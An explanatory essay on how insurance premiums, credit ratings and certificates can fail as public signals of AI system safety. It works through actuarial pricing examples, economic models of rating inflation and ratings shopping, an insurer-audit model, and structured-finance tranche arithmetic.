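# Insurance premiums and credit ratings as public signals of safety

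## What a premium, a credit rating and a certificate say

An insurance premium is the price of a promise to pay for a specified kind of loss. A credit rating is an agency's graded opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. A safety certificate is a statement that a product passed a set of tests. Private firms produce these signals and are usually paid by the company they assess. Each signal condenses a long investigation into a form that outsiders can read quickly, so a procurement officer or judge who cannot examine a bond or a machine can still look up its rating or certificate.

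AI systems are beginning to acquire signals of this sort. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes a market in which some large insurers exclude AI losses from their ordinary policies while start-ups compete to sell dedicated cover. Trout, who works for one of those start-ups, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), attributes the boom to young AI vendors who want to reassure wary corporate customers and can do so more easily with proof of insurance or a certificate. If customers, regulators and courts all accept that reassurance, a low premium could come to stand for safety, much as a top credit rating did before the financial crisis of 2008. Before the crisis, rating agencies gave high grades to large amounts of structured finance, securities that banks made by pooling loans and selling claims on the pool in ranked layers.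 Investors who relied on those grades took heavy losses.

### The make-up of a premium

Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook of the Casualty Actuarial Society, give the basic equation:

Premium = losses + loss adjustment expenses + underwriting expenses + underwriting profit

Loss adjustment expenses are the costs of handling claims, including legal defense. Underwriting expenses cover commissions, advertising, general overheads and taxes. The profit term pays for the capital the insurer has to hold in case claims exceed premiums.

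"Losses" here means the compensation that insurers owe claimants under the terms of their policies, as defined in Werner and Modlin's textbook. Harm that the insurer does not have to pay for under the policy is not a loss in this sense, however large it is. The pure premium is the expected payout on a policy, before costs, capital charges and profit. Actuaries compute it by multiplying the frequency of claims by the average cost of a claim. In the textbook's example, 100,000 claims on 2 million insured units give a frequency of 5%. At an average of $3,000 a claim, the pure premium is $150 a unit.

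Insurers then add loadings to the pure premium to set the price. Another of Werner and Modlin's examples starts from $180 of expected losses and claims-handling costs and adds $20 of fixed expenses. Costs that rise with the premium, such as premium taxes, take 15% of the premium, and the company wants 5% as profit. The premium therefore has to be $200 divided by 0.80, or $250. Suppose the company can charge only $235 in its market. It can still earn its 5% profit by cutting fixed expenses from $20 to $8, for instance with a smaller marketing budget or fewer staff. The customer then pays 6% less, though their risk hasn't changed.

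The charge for capital depends on the insurer as well as on the risk. IRMI's *Fair Premiums, Risk Margins, and Solvency Considerations in Commercial Insurance Pricing*, a commentary for insurance professionals, explains that a large insurer with tens of thousands of policies can predict its losses well and needs only a small margin for error, while a small insurer, or one offering a very large amount of cover, needs a large margin. Two insurers could therefore agree on how dangerous a product is and still quote different prices for it.

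Three terms of the contract determine how much of the harm enters the calculation. The deductible is the first part of each loss, which the policyholder bears. An exclusion removes a named kind of loss from cover. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. Liability policies often have two limits. Palmer (2006), in *Increased Limits Ratemaking for Liability Insurance*, gives the example of a policy that pays up to $1m for one occurrence and no more than $2m for all occurrences in a year.

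To price a policy with a limit, an actuary caps each loss at that limit and then averages the results. Palmer gives an example with five losses of $50,000, $75,000, $150,000, $250,000 and $1.25m. The average is $85,000 under a $100,000 limit and $305,000 under a $1m limit. Without a limit it is $355,000, which neither price reflects.

### Two systems with similar premiums

Suppose AI system A has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1m loss. System B has the same risk, plus a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10bn loss. Both developers buy liability cover with a $5m limit per occurrence, and the $10bn loss counts as a single occurrence.

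System A's pure premium is 2% of $1m, or $20,000. System B's is $25,000, which is $20,000 plus 0.1% of $5m, the most the insurer would pay in the catastrophe. System A's expected harm is also $20,000 a year, but system B's is $20,000 plus 0.1% of $10bn, or $10,020,000, about 500 times as much. Loadings widen the price gap only slightly. With fixed expenses of $5,000 a policy and Werner and Modlin's percentages, the developers would pay $31,250 and $37,500. A capital charge for B's greater volatility would add something, but that charge is limited too, because the insurer can never lose more than $5m on the event.

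Different contract terms move the numbers as follows. The deductible in the third row comes off each loss before the limit applies.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $20,000 | $10,020,000 |
| Pure premium, $5m limit | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Pure premium, $5m limit and $500,000 deductible | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Pure premium, $5m limit, catastrophe excluded | $20,000 | $20,000 |
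| Pure premium, $1m limit | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| Pure premium, $100m limit | $20,000 | $120,000 |

The ranking can even reverse. If B's developer halves the chance of the $1m loss by improving everyday reliability, B's pure premium at the $5m limit falls to $15,000, a quarter below A's, while B's expected harm barely changes. The lower premium would correctly reflect that fewer customers would suffer the routine failure, but anyone who took it as a measure of overall safety would choose the wrong system.

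The last row of the table suggests a remedy, which is to ask for quotes at several limits. A's pure premium stops rising once the limit reaches $1m, whereas B's rises by $1,000 for every further $1m of cover, so the difference between quotes would reveal the risk of catastrophe. But very large losses are rare, and Palmer explains that actuaries therefore usually estimate the extra charge for higher limits from pooled experience across a whole class of business or the whole country. A steep charge would then reflect losses across the class and might reveal little about one system within it. Past data also understate large losses, because when a loss exceeds the limit, the insurer normally records only its own payment. If system B had caused its $10bn loss, the insurer's records would show a $5m claim. Such quotes may also not exist for AI, since according to Trout insurers do not want to offer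 affirmative cover of AI catastrophes.

### Other reasons for a low premium

Competition affects premiums a good deal. Werner and Modlin describe a cycle in which insurers, after some profitable years, compete for market share by charging less than their own actuaries recommend, until poor results force them to raise prices again. In one of their cases, the actuaries calculate that the average premium should be $1,200, but the company may leave its price at $1,000 because its competitor charges the same and it is already losing customers. An insurer may also accept a loss on a new customer to earn a profit later. In an example from the same textbook, a 22-year-old driver pays $810 in the first year and costs the insurer $835, but becomes profitable by the second year.

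Some features of AI insurance would make its premiums a weaker signal of safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report that AIUC led with insurers, AI laboratories and academics, proposes pricing AI cover by multiplying the severity, probability and volume of incidents by factors for the system's design, its sector and its accumulation risk, which is the chance that one cause produces losses at many policyholders together. It recommends adjusting the price for tested performance, which would make the premium more informative. It also advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures of the underlying AI model, because three suppliers account for over 80% of the market and a defect in one supplier's model could affect every policyholder who builds on it. This exclusion is prudent for an insurer, but it means the premium would not reflect one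 of the dangers that a regulator would most want to see.

Some cover is cheap because insurers haven't priced the AI risk. Trout and colleagues say that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent cover, meaning losses that older cyber, professional or general liability policies may cover because their wording neither includes nor excludes them. A company that adopts a dangerous system under such a policy may see no change in its premium. Even when insurers do price AI risk, Trout expects that they may have to rely on company size, scale of deployment and sector. He argues that this would still restrain the industry, since a company that deploys more would pay more. He may be right about the incentive, but a careful and a careless developer matched on all three would pay the same premium, so an outsider could infer their rough size from it but not which was safer.

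A developer with few assets has a simpler reason to buy little cover. If it owns $3m, a judgment for $10bn costs it $3m, so it gains little by insuring itself for more. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The low limit on its cover keeps its premium low, and victims or taxpayers bear the rest of the loss. Trout expects the largest AI companies to use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent, so the premium is a price the company charges itself.

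Even unlimited cover would also leave a gap between harm and liability. A liability insurer pays when the law makes its policyholder pay, and both good lawyers and good engineers can reduce those payments. Trout notes that in cyber insurance, lawyers provided by insurers have sometimes kept investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may reduce the insurer's expected payout, and over time the premium, while making the next breach more likely.

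### What agencies grade and what certifiers attest

A credit rating ranks a debt's risk relative to that of other debts but includes no dollar figure, which leaves investors to work out the price. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010) describes ratings as opinions that agencies express in a hierarchy of letters, with AAA the highest and safest. The *Updated Investor Bulletin* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, calls them estimates of the relative level of credit risk and warns that they are third-party assessments, not the SEC's own. S&P Global Ratings (2025), one of the three dominant agencies, defines its rating of a particular debt as "a forward-looking opinion about the creditworthiness" of the borrower with respect to that debt.

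A credit rating grades something close to what the investor cares about, which is whether the borrower will pay in full and on time, and no policy limit restricts it to part of the loss. But if a AAA bond defaults, the agency does not compensate the bondholder, and loses only reputation and perhaps future fees. The chapter *What is a rating and what is it not?* stresses that a rating is legally an opinion and not an investment recommendation, so investors are still responsible for their own due diligence, and that this status shields American agencies from liability claims through the constitutional protection of free speech. An insurer, by contrast, has its own money at stake, but only for the part of the harm that falls within the policy. In system B's catastrophe it would lose $5m, or 0.05% of the total.

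The borrower usually pays for its own credit rating, an arrangement known as issuer-pays, so the agency depends for income on companies that want high grades. Insurance is similar in that the AI developer pays the premium and can switch to an insurer that charges less. But an insurer that charges too little still has to pay the claims.

An insurer certificate is a statement by an insurer, or by a body tied to one, that a system passed its tests. AIUC-1, AIUC's private standard for AI agents, is an example. The certificate covers the system's conduct on particular tests at a particular time, and the company that wants it usually pays for it. Trout and colleagues see an advantage over the questionnaires insurers have long relied on, which applicants often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. They concede that certified agents can still carry very different risks. An agent that executes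 trades for a brokerage and one that summarises documents inside a law firm may use the same model and safeguards, yet the chance and size of a loss differ enormously. Trout and colleagues also want the technical tests repeated often, for instance every quarter, because attacks and models change month by month.

If a certificate proves wrong, the issuer's loss depends on whether it also insured the system. An insurer that did so pays claims up to the policy limit. A body that only certifies has no policy to pay out on, so its position is roughly that of a rating agency.

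### Regulators, buyers and courts

An understaffed regulator could use a certificate to decide whom to inspect, or accept it as proof of compliance. Trout and colleagues ask governments to recognise effective private standards in regulatory guidance and public purchasing rules. A regulator might also use premiums across an industry as an early warning, though the two systems above show how premiums could fail to reflect a catastrophic risk.

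A hospital or bank choosing between AI vendors wants to know whether the product will work and whether someone will pay if it fails. Insurance bears directly on payment, and for a buyer worried about ordinary errors, a low premium on broad cover is also fair evidence of reliability. People outside the contract whom the system might injure have no say in the choice of vendor, and they are the most likely to bear any loss above the policy limit.

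The value of these signals in court depends on the liability rule. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main routes to liability in the United States. Under negligence, a defendant is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, and a certificate could serve as evidence of that care. Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the defendant pays for foreseeable harm even if it was careful, so a certificate would matter much less. A premium seems weaker evidence of care than a certificate, since it depends on the coverage limit, the market and the insurer's costs as well as the developer's conduct.

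Instead of relying on the signal, all three audiences could rely on independent scrutiny, which is examination of a system by people whom its maker, seller and insurer neither choose nor control. Government inspectors and academics with a legal right of access qualify. An insurer's own testers and an auditor hired by the developer do not, however skilled they are, because the insurer or developer could suppress or soften their findings. Crowding out happens when one party checks less because another party's signal is available, as when a regulator stops inspecting systems that hold a certificate.

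How much such a fall would matter depends partly on autonomy, the extent to which an AI system acts without a person approving each action. Weil and colleagues distinguish AI agents from AI tools by how far they act directly in the world, towards long-term goals, with little human intervention. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask whether a system recommends actions or executes them, and how much human oversight it has. A clerk may catch a mistake in a payment that software only recommends, but if the software makes payments itself, one error can repeat thousands of times before anyone looks. The possible loss can then grow past the policy limit, and the pure premium excludes any loss above that limit.

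## Models of when a public signal replaces checking

Suppose a company is thinking of buying an AI system and could check it first. The check costs c. If the system is unsafe, it will cause the company a loss of L, and the check has a probability d of finding the fault in time. The company doesn't know whether the system is unsafe but puts the chance at p. On average the check is worth p × d × L, so it pays when

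p × d × L > c

If L is $10m, d is 0.5 and c is $100,000, the check pays when p is above 2%. A buyer who initially believes p is 5% expects the check to save $250,000, so runs it.

Suppose a certifier tests every system, and 95% of safe systems and 19% of unsafe ones pass. Of 10,000 systems, 500 are unsafe, and 95 of those pass, along with 9,025 of the 9,500 safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability p that a certified system is unsafe is 95 out of 9,120, or about 1%, down from 5%. Checking a certified system is therefore worth about $52,000, roughly half what it costs, so the buyer is right to stop checking.

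Suppose instead that the tests are useless and unsafe systems also pass 95% of the time. Then 475 of 9,500 certified systems are unsafe, and p is still 5%. A buyer who stops checking saves $100,000 and gives up $250,000. The certificate looks the same in both cases, so the buyer needs to know how often unsafe systems pass, which is much harder to find out than whether this system passed. With these numbers, the buyer gains by not checking only if fewer than about 37% of unsafe systems pass.

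Even an honest and accurate certificate can lead to too little checking, because buyers count only their own losses. If a failure would cost the buyer $10m and other people $90m, a check at p = 1% is worth about $520,000 to everyone together, but the buyer will still skip it.

A certificate can only displace checking that would otherwise have happened. If the system is so hard to inspect that a check finds one fault in ten (d = 0.1), checking is worthwhile only when p is above 10%. A buyer who puts p at 5% would not have checked anyway, so even a mediocre certificate may be an improvement.

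A public signal has another drawback when there are several buyers. Suppose each of ten buyers finds it worthwhile to have results from 400 tests before deciding. If a certifier publishes the results of 300, each buyer needs to run only 100 more to be as well informed. But the total number of tests falls from 4,000 to 1,300, and any mistake by the certifier affects all ten buyers. This matters little if the buyers would have kept their results to themselves, but a good deal if they would have shared them, for instance by reporting faults to a public database.

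The models so far treat the certifier's pass rates as fixed. Economists have also modelled how certifiers choose what to reveal, and how the companies that pay them affect that choice.

### Why a certifier might reveal little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier that can discover a seller's quality and decides how much to tell buyers. He found that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

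A certifier can earn more by disclosing only that a seller paid, as a simplified case shows. Suppose sellers' products are worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and only the seller knows a product's value. If the certifier publishes exact values, its most profitable fee is $25. The better half of the sellers pay it, so the certifier earns $12.50 per seller in the market. If it instead gives every paying seller the same certificate, and buyers assume that a seller without one has the worst product, certified products sell for the average value of $50. Every seller will then pay almost $50 to avoid being taken for the worst, so the certifier earns about four times as much.

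Buyers in this model make no mistakes, so they know the certificate reveals very little and pay only the average price. The result assumes a single certifier that can commit in advance to a disclosure rule, and sellers who cannot change their quality. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, presumably because the better sellers would move to a certifier that let them stand out. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets sellers choose their quality. The certifier then raises quality somewhat, since better-informed buyers give sellers a reason to improve, but quality remains lower than it would be if buyers knew everything.

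Some real certifiers hold back detail. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on labels and certificates, gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory, an American product tester that awards a pass or fail and typically keeps the exact results confidential. By contrast, the EnergyGuide label, which is mandatory for large appliances in the United States, gives exact figures for energy use. A pass mark is enough for the buyer in the example above only if the buyer also knows how often unsafe systems pass.

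### Choosing among honest raters

Ratings shopping, in which a company asks several raters for an assessment and publishes the most favourable, can mislead buyers even when every rater is honest. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, in a paper discussed below, summarise a 2009 model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which agencies truthfully report what they find, but noisier ratings give issuers more opportunity to shop and take advantage of naive investors. Shopping would achieve nothing if raters measured quality perfectly, because they would all agree. When raters make independent errors, the most favourable rating is often the one with the largest error in the company's favour.

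To measure the effect, suppose the seller in the earlier certificate example may approach several certifiers and shows the buyer only a pass. Each certifier is as accurate as before and makes its errors independently of the others.

| Certifiers approached | Chance that an unsafe system gets a pass | Chance that a certified system is unsafe | Value of a $100,000 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1.0% | $52,000 |
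| 2 | 34% | 1.8% | $89,000 |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4% | $120,000 |
| 5 | 65% | 3.3% | $166,000 |

A buyer who assumes that the seller asked one certifier believes p is 1% and stops checking. If the seller actually asked three, this is a mistake, even though no certifier has lied or lowered its standards.

The result depends on buyers not asking what the seller left out. A buyer who knew the number of attempts could use the right row of the table. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) also describes work by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole on sellers who face strict and lenient certifiers. If a failure stays secret, a seller may go to a strict certifier first and settle for a lenient one afterwards. Requiring disclosure of every assessment, including failures, would be a direct remedy.

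### When raters inflate

Rating agencies have long answered doubts about their honesty by arguing that selling false ratings would ruin their reputation. Bolton and colleagues test this argument in a model where agencies can lie.

In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, while a bad one defaults with some probability. The agency receives a private, imperfect signal of the investment's quality and offers the issuer a report. The issuer sees the report before deciding whether to buy it, so the agency earns its fee only for a favourable grade. Some investors are sophisticated and understand these incentives, while the rest are trusting and take grades at face value. If a highly graded investment defaults, investors can tell whether the agency lied, and they ignore its later reports if it did.

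In this model, a rating agency inflates its grades when the fee is larger than the profits it expects to lose from damage to its reputation. Suppose its signal is right 90% of the time, a bad investment defaults 20% of the time, and losing its reputation would cost it $10m in future profits. If it gives a high grade despite a bad signal, the chance of exposure is 90% of 20%, or 18%. The expected cost is $1.8m, so it will lie for any fee above that. If only 5% of bad investments default in a boom, the expected cost falls to $450,000 and the agency will lie for much smaller fees.

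The fee an issuer will pay depends on how many investors are trusting. An inflated grade gives sophisticated investors no information, so they don't buy at the high price the issuer sets. Trusting investors buy twice as much as they would without a grade. When there are enough of them, the issuer can pay the agency more than its reputation is worth, and the total gains from trade are then lower than if there were no agency. Bolton and colleagues suggest that trusting investors might be pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on returns, or managers whose rules allow them to buy only highly rated assets. In both cases, the managers have little incentive to check the rating. A procurement officer who is accountable for paperwork but not for accidents would be in much the same position.

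In *The Credit Ratings Game*, two agencies produce a worse outcome than one in a broad range of cases, because the issuer has more chances to find a favourable report. This seems to contradict Lizzeri, but his certifiers commit in advance to what they will disclose and his buyers draw the right conclusions from it, while the agencies in *The Credit Ratings Game* cannot commit and some of their readers are naive. AI certification has features of both models. A published standard binds the certifier to a test, but certification is closer to the ratings market if sellers can hide their failures and buyers don't ask about them.

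Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the Raters*, let the agency's reputation develop over time. They found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough part of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is always too lax with some probability, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates with certainty. An early version of the model, as Bolton and colleagues summarise it, could produce cycles in which an agency earns trust by being accurate and then spends it on fees for inflated ratings. So a good record might come just before a bad period. The lesson for AI insurance is that a specialist whose whole income comes from certifying AI agents has less to restrain it than a large insurer with a century of fire and marine business. (The specialist may know far more about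 AI, which the model leaves out.)

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of a reputation changes with fee income, default rates and competition for analysts. In their model too, ratings are less accurate in booms.

In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley model a market in which reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments, even though issuers pay for them. Some distortion remains because issuers can keep ratings secret, but Cole and Cooley think regulators' reliance on ratings is the more serious problem. They differ from Bolton and colleagues largely on how quickly and reliably failures expose a bad rater. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always recognise a lie after a default, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". If investors often can't, reputation restrains agencies even less than their model implies.

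Reputation is a weaker check on certifiers when disasters are rare. System B from the previous section had a 0.1% annual chance of a $10bn loss. If a certifier's private signal that such a risk exists is 90% reliable, and exposure would cost it $10m in future profits, a false certificate has an expected annual cost to the certifier of about $9,000. The certifier could ignore that risk for decades and keep an excellent record.

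Bolton and colleagues also examine remedies. An agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main agencies required issuers to pay up front, whatever the grade. In the model, this removes the reason to inflate ratings but leaves issuers free to shop for the best one, so every rating an issuer requests would also have to be made public. Up-front payment might also weaken the agencies' reason to invest in accurate methods, since they would earn the fee anyway. Bolton and colleagues therefore want some oversight of methodology.

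### Rules that reward a high grade

Partnoy's law review article *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) gives another explanation of why issuers pay for ratings. If a rule allows a fund to hold only bonds with a high grade, that grade gives the issuer access to the fund's money even if the grade carries no information. Partnoy called this a regulatory licence. US rules relied in this way on grades from nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs), a category the SEC created in 1975.

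If Partnoy is right, issuers will keep paying for high grades after investors stop believing them, and agencies will keep their customers after conspicuous mistakes. Demand should bunch at the lowest grade that satisfies the rule. Fees should fall if regulators remove ratings from the rule, even if the ratings stay just as accurate. These predictions would not follow if agencies sold only information.

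A licence, meaning a legal privilege for buyers of certified products, also changes the buyer's decision, but it does so by lowering L, the buyer's own loss if things go wrong, whereas an informative certificate lowers p. Suppose a law limits the liability of anyone who bought a certified system, and the buyer's potential loss falls from $10m to $3m. The check is now worthwhile only when p is above 6.7%, so a buyer who believes that p is 5% will stop checking even if they know the certificate is uninformative.

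Opp, Opp and Harris (2010), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, model how rules that reward high ratings affect a rating agency. Issuers pay the agency for ratings, and the agency has to spend money to learn anything about the securities it rates. Without such rules, agencies generally publish informative ratings. If the regulatory reward for a high rating is large enough, they stop gathering information and sell high ratings.

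Suppose an agency investigates 100 securities at $200,000 each, finds that 60 are sound, and gives only those a high grade. Each high grade that investors believe is worth $1m to its issuer, and the agency can charge the full amount, so it earns $60m less $20m in costs, or $40m. If it gave high grades without investigating, it would earn nothing, because investors wouldn't believe them. Suppose a rule then makes any high grade, believed or not, worth an extra sum, b, to the issuer. Investigating now earns $40m + 60b, while giving every security a high grade without investigating earns 100b. If b is above $1m, the agency earns more by not investigating. All 100 securities then get a high grade, and investors learn nothing from the grades.

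Smaller rewards have less predictable effects. In the published version, Opp and colleagues found that rules favouring high ratings always increase the volume of highly rated securities but may make ratings either more or less informative, which this arithmetic leaves out. Their argument doesn't oppose every use of private grades in public rules, but it does suggest that regulators should worry about the size of the reward, and that a legal privilege for certified AI systems could do the most damage when it is most generous.

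A regulator might try to compensate by demanding a higher grade. Josephson and Shapiro (2015), in *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance*, modelled an agency that both designs and rates securities, some of them for investors who must meet minimum quality requirements. In the model, raising those requirements increased rating inflation. The agency's role in design matters to this result, and a certifier that also advised AI developers on how to pass would have a similar role.

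Efing considers a bank regulator who can't see how risky a bank's assets are and must choose whether to tie the bank's capital requirement to credit ratings. Using ratings is better if they are truthful, because the regulator can restrain risky banks without restraining safe ones, but worse if the rating agency colludes with the bank. The best result comes from using ratings and disciplining the agencies, though a regulator can't punish agencies for bad ratings unless it can detect them, and it will lose that ability if it stops examining anything itself.

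### An insurer that can look

Unlike the agencies in these models, an insurer pays claims and can demand to inspect its customer. In the reputation example, the agency lied for any fee above $1.8m. Suppose that it also insures the investment for $5m and charges the premium for a safe one. If its signal is bad, it expects to pay 18% of $5m, or $900,000, in claims, so it will lie only for a fee above $2.7m.

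However, the insurer could charge the risky customer an extra $900,000 in a private premium. That would offset the cost of its claims, and the fee that tempts it to issue a false public certificate would be back to $1.8m. Having money at stake gives an insurer good reason to estimate risk carefully, up to the policy limit, but much less reason to publish the estimate. A buyer who could see the premium and the terms would learn more than one who saw only the certificate.

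Insurance also affects buyers who don't treat it as a signal of safety. If the seller's policy will pay the first $5m of the buyer's $10m loss, the buyer has only $5m at risk, and checking is worth the cost only when p is above 4%. In the shopping table, a buyer who understood that the seller had approached three certifiers would have checked at p = 2.4%, but with this cover the same buyer would not.

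*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026), a September preprint, models an insurer that can inspect whether a firm still has people skilled enough to catch an AI's mistakes. When AI writes a fluent medical report or audit, the client can't tell from the document whether the firm has such people. The firm can signal that it does by promising to pay damages if an error gets through, because a competent firm expects to pay less often than one that only pretends to be competent. The promise is credible only up to the amount that the firm and its insurer could pay.

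In Bauer's illustrative case, the AI fails on 25% of jobs, and clients can prove 60% of the failures that nobody catches. A competent firm catches 84% of the AI's errors and a pretender 17%. The firm has capital of 1.2, in arbitrary units. Without insurance it can promise 1.2, which costs the pretender about 0.12 more than it costs the competent firm. This difference deters pretenders. An insurer with capacity of 1.8 raises the possible promise to 3, of which the firm bears 40%. If the insurer doesn't inspect its customers, it charges both firms the same premium, so their costs differ only on the 40% that each pays itself. That share is 1.2, the same as the uninsured promise, so the difference in cost is still about 0.12 and the larger promise deters pretenders no better than the smaller one.

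This cancellation is exact in the model, however much capacity the insurer has. If the insurer audits perfectly and charges each firm for its own risk, the difference rises to 0.34. More capacity therefore makes a single certificate better at telling firms apart only to the extent that the insurer audits them. When an insurer provides capacity without audits and charges the whole profession one rate, competent firms subsidise incompetent ones. The promise then becomes more expensive for everybody and only larger contracts can justify it, so small engagements lose their signal.

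Bauer finds that an insurer left alone audits nothing, even though one might expect it to audit to protect its own money. If the whole profession pays a single rate, an audit would force the insurer to charge competent firms less, and it would lose the subsidy it collects from them. If the insurer already prices on the assumption that only competent firms buy the cover, an audit wouldn't change the equilibrium price. Either way the insurer pays for the audit, while the benefits go to the firms and their clients. In Bauer's illustration, an insurer that never audits pays out 26 cents in claims for each premium dollar from competent firms, against 80 cents if it audits fully. This depends on the insurer keeping its customers when it overcharges competent firms. Strong competition would presumably weaken the result, since a rival that did audit could offer those firms a better price, and Bauer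 concedes that the mix of customers may change in that direction.

Clients learn part of what an insurer's audit finds, because insurance terms appear in tenders and brokers' ratings. If they learn much of it, they no longer need the firm's promise and won't pay extra for it. When 35% of the insurer's information reaches clients, the promise works for the widest share of jobs if the audit identifies the firm's type 82% of the time. When 95% reaches them, that rate falls to about 16%. This leakage need not harm clients, because they learn from the audit directly, but it makes them rely more on the insurer's inspection. Bauer notes that if the insurer audits with the same AI models that the firm uses, it may share their blind spots.

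Bauer's single-author paper is theoretical, has not been peer reviewed, and builds heavily on four of his earlier papers. Its numbers are scenario values, not estimates. Firms in the model can choose only between one certificate and none, and even where the certificate could separate good firms from bad, there may be another equilibrium in which nobody buys it. Bauer also initially assumes that insurers don't reject bad applicants. When he relaxes this, a policy with a high limit conveys information because the insurer has turned others away, but he doesn't show that clients could rely on it.

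Bauer advises regulators to require insurers to disclose how they inspect their customers, so that firms can pay for real scrutiny and clients can see which firms did. He also proposes a test using the generative AI exclusions that some insurers began adding to general liability policies in January 2026, which reduced the available cover for reasons unrelated to any one firm. If he is right, firms whose insurers inspect them should then offer guarantees over a narrower range of contract sizes. Firms whose insurers rely on revenue and claims history should lose their largest guaranteed contracts, but their range should not narrow. If both groups shrink in the same way, the amount of insurance money matters more than he thinks and inspection matters less.

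## Statistical studies of structured-finance ratings

In several of the models above, agencies inflate grades once complex products bring in enough of their income. These products were a major source of income before 2008. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports that Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products, against 32% from corporate bonds, its traditional business. About 60% of structured products worldwide had a AAA rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) counts 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

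These totals don't prove that agencies inflated their grades, because an honest agency that misjudged how mortgages behave in a housing crash would also have had to downgrade thousands of securities at once. To tell inflation from error, economists have compared the grades with the agencies' own models, the quality of the underlying loans and later losses.

### Two bonds and a senior tranche

Coval and colleagues explain pooling with an example of two bonds. Each pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and has a 10% chance of default. A bank pools the bonds and sells two $1 claims, called tranches, on the pool. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of losses, so it defaults if either bond does, while the senior tranche defaults only if both bonds do.

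A bank can pool two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and issue two equal claims on the pool, the senior of which fails only if both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 1% chance of failing, so half of the pool is now much safer than either bond. With three bonds and three claims, the most senior claim fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the junior one 27.1%, so two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than the bonds themselves.

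This depends on the bonds not defaulting together. Correlation measures that tendency, from 0 for independent defaults to 1 for bonds that always default together. If each bond defaults with probability p and the correlation is r, the chance that both default is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

At a correlation of 0.2 this is 1% plus 0.2 × 9%, or 2.8%.

| Correlation | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
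|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Each row adds up to 20% because the pool's expected loss is the same whatever the correlation. A higher correlation only moves losses from the junior tranche to the senior one. An agency that underestimates correlation will therefore rate the senior tranche, where the AAA ratings are, too highly. Agencies had little experience estimating correlation because they had always rated companies one at a time and didn't need to know whether two would fail together.

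An error in the estimated default rate also has a larger effect on the senior tranche than on the bonds. If the true chance of default is 15% instead of 10%, the risk of each bond rises by half, but the risk of the senior tranche more than doubles, from 1% to 2.25%. With three bonds, it more than triples, from 0.1% to 0.34%.

The same arithmetic applies to an insurer of AI agents. If two agents each have a 10% chance of causing a large claim, the insurer faces both claims 1% of the time when the causes are unrelated, but up to 10% of the time when the cause is a defect in a model that both agents use. Trout and colleagues call this accumulation risk.

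### Pooling the tranches again

Junior tranches are hard to sell to cautious investors, so banks pooled them too. Two junior tranches from separate two-bond pools each fail 19% of the time. If a bank pools them and sells new senior and junior claims, the new senior claim fails only when both original junior tranches do, which happens 3.6% of the time if all defaults are independent. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) are securities made by pooling debts and selling tranches, and a CDO made from tranches of other CDOs is a CDO-squared.

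Coval and colleagues simulated both rounds. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, gave each bond a 5% chance of default over five years, and assumed that investors recover half their money after a default. Within a pool the correlation was 0.2, and between pools it was zero. The junior tranche of each pool absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool, the mezzanine tranche took losses between 6% and 12%, and the senior tranche took the rest. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided that pool at the same points. To assign grades, they compared each tranche's simulated risk with the historical default rates that Fitch, the third large agency, attached to its grades. (The table omits plus and minus signs.)

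| | As assumed | Default risk 7.5% | Default risk 10% | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, senior | AAA | AAA | A | A | BBB |
| First round, mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | BB | B |
| Second round, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Second round, mezzanine | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | B | C |

The second-round mezzanine tranche and the first-round senior tranche both start with a AAA rating. If the bonds' default risk rose from 5% to 7.5%, their own rating would fall but stay within the BB range, while the second-round mezzanine tranche would fall to BBB. At a default risk of 10%, that tranche would lose half of its expected payoff, and the first-round senior tranche would lose 0.01%.

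Each mezzanine tranche covers a narrow band of losses, so a small rise in defaults can wipe out the whole tranche. Under the original assumptions, about 2% of the mezzanine tranches fail, and the cushion in the second pool easily absorbs those losses. When the bonds' risk doubles, the risk of each mezzanine tranche rises more than tenfold, judging by Fitch's default rates, and the cushion is far too small.

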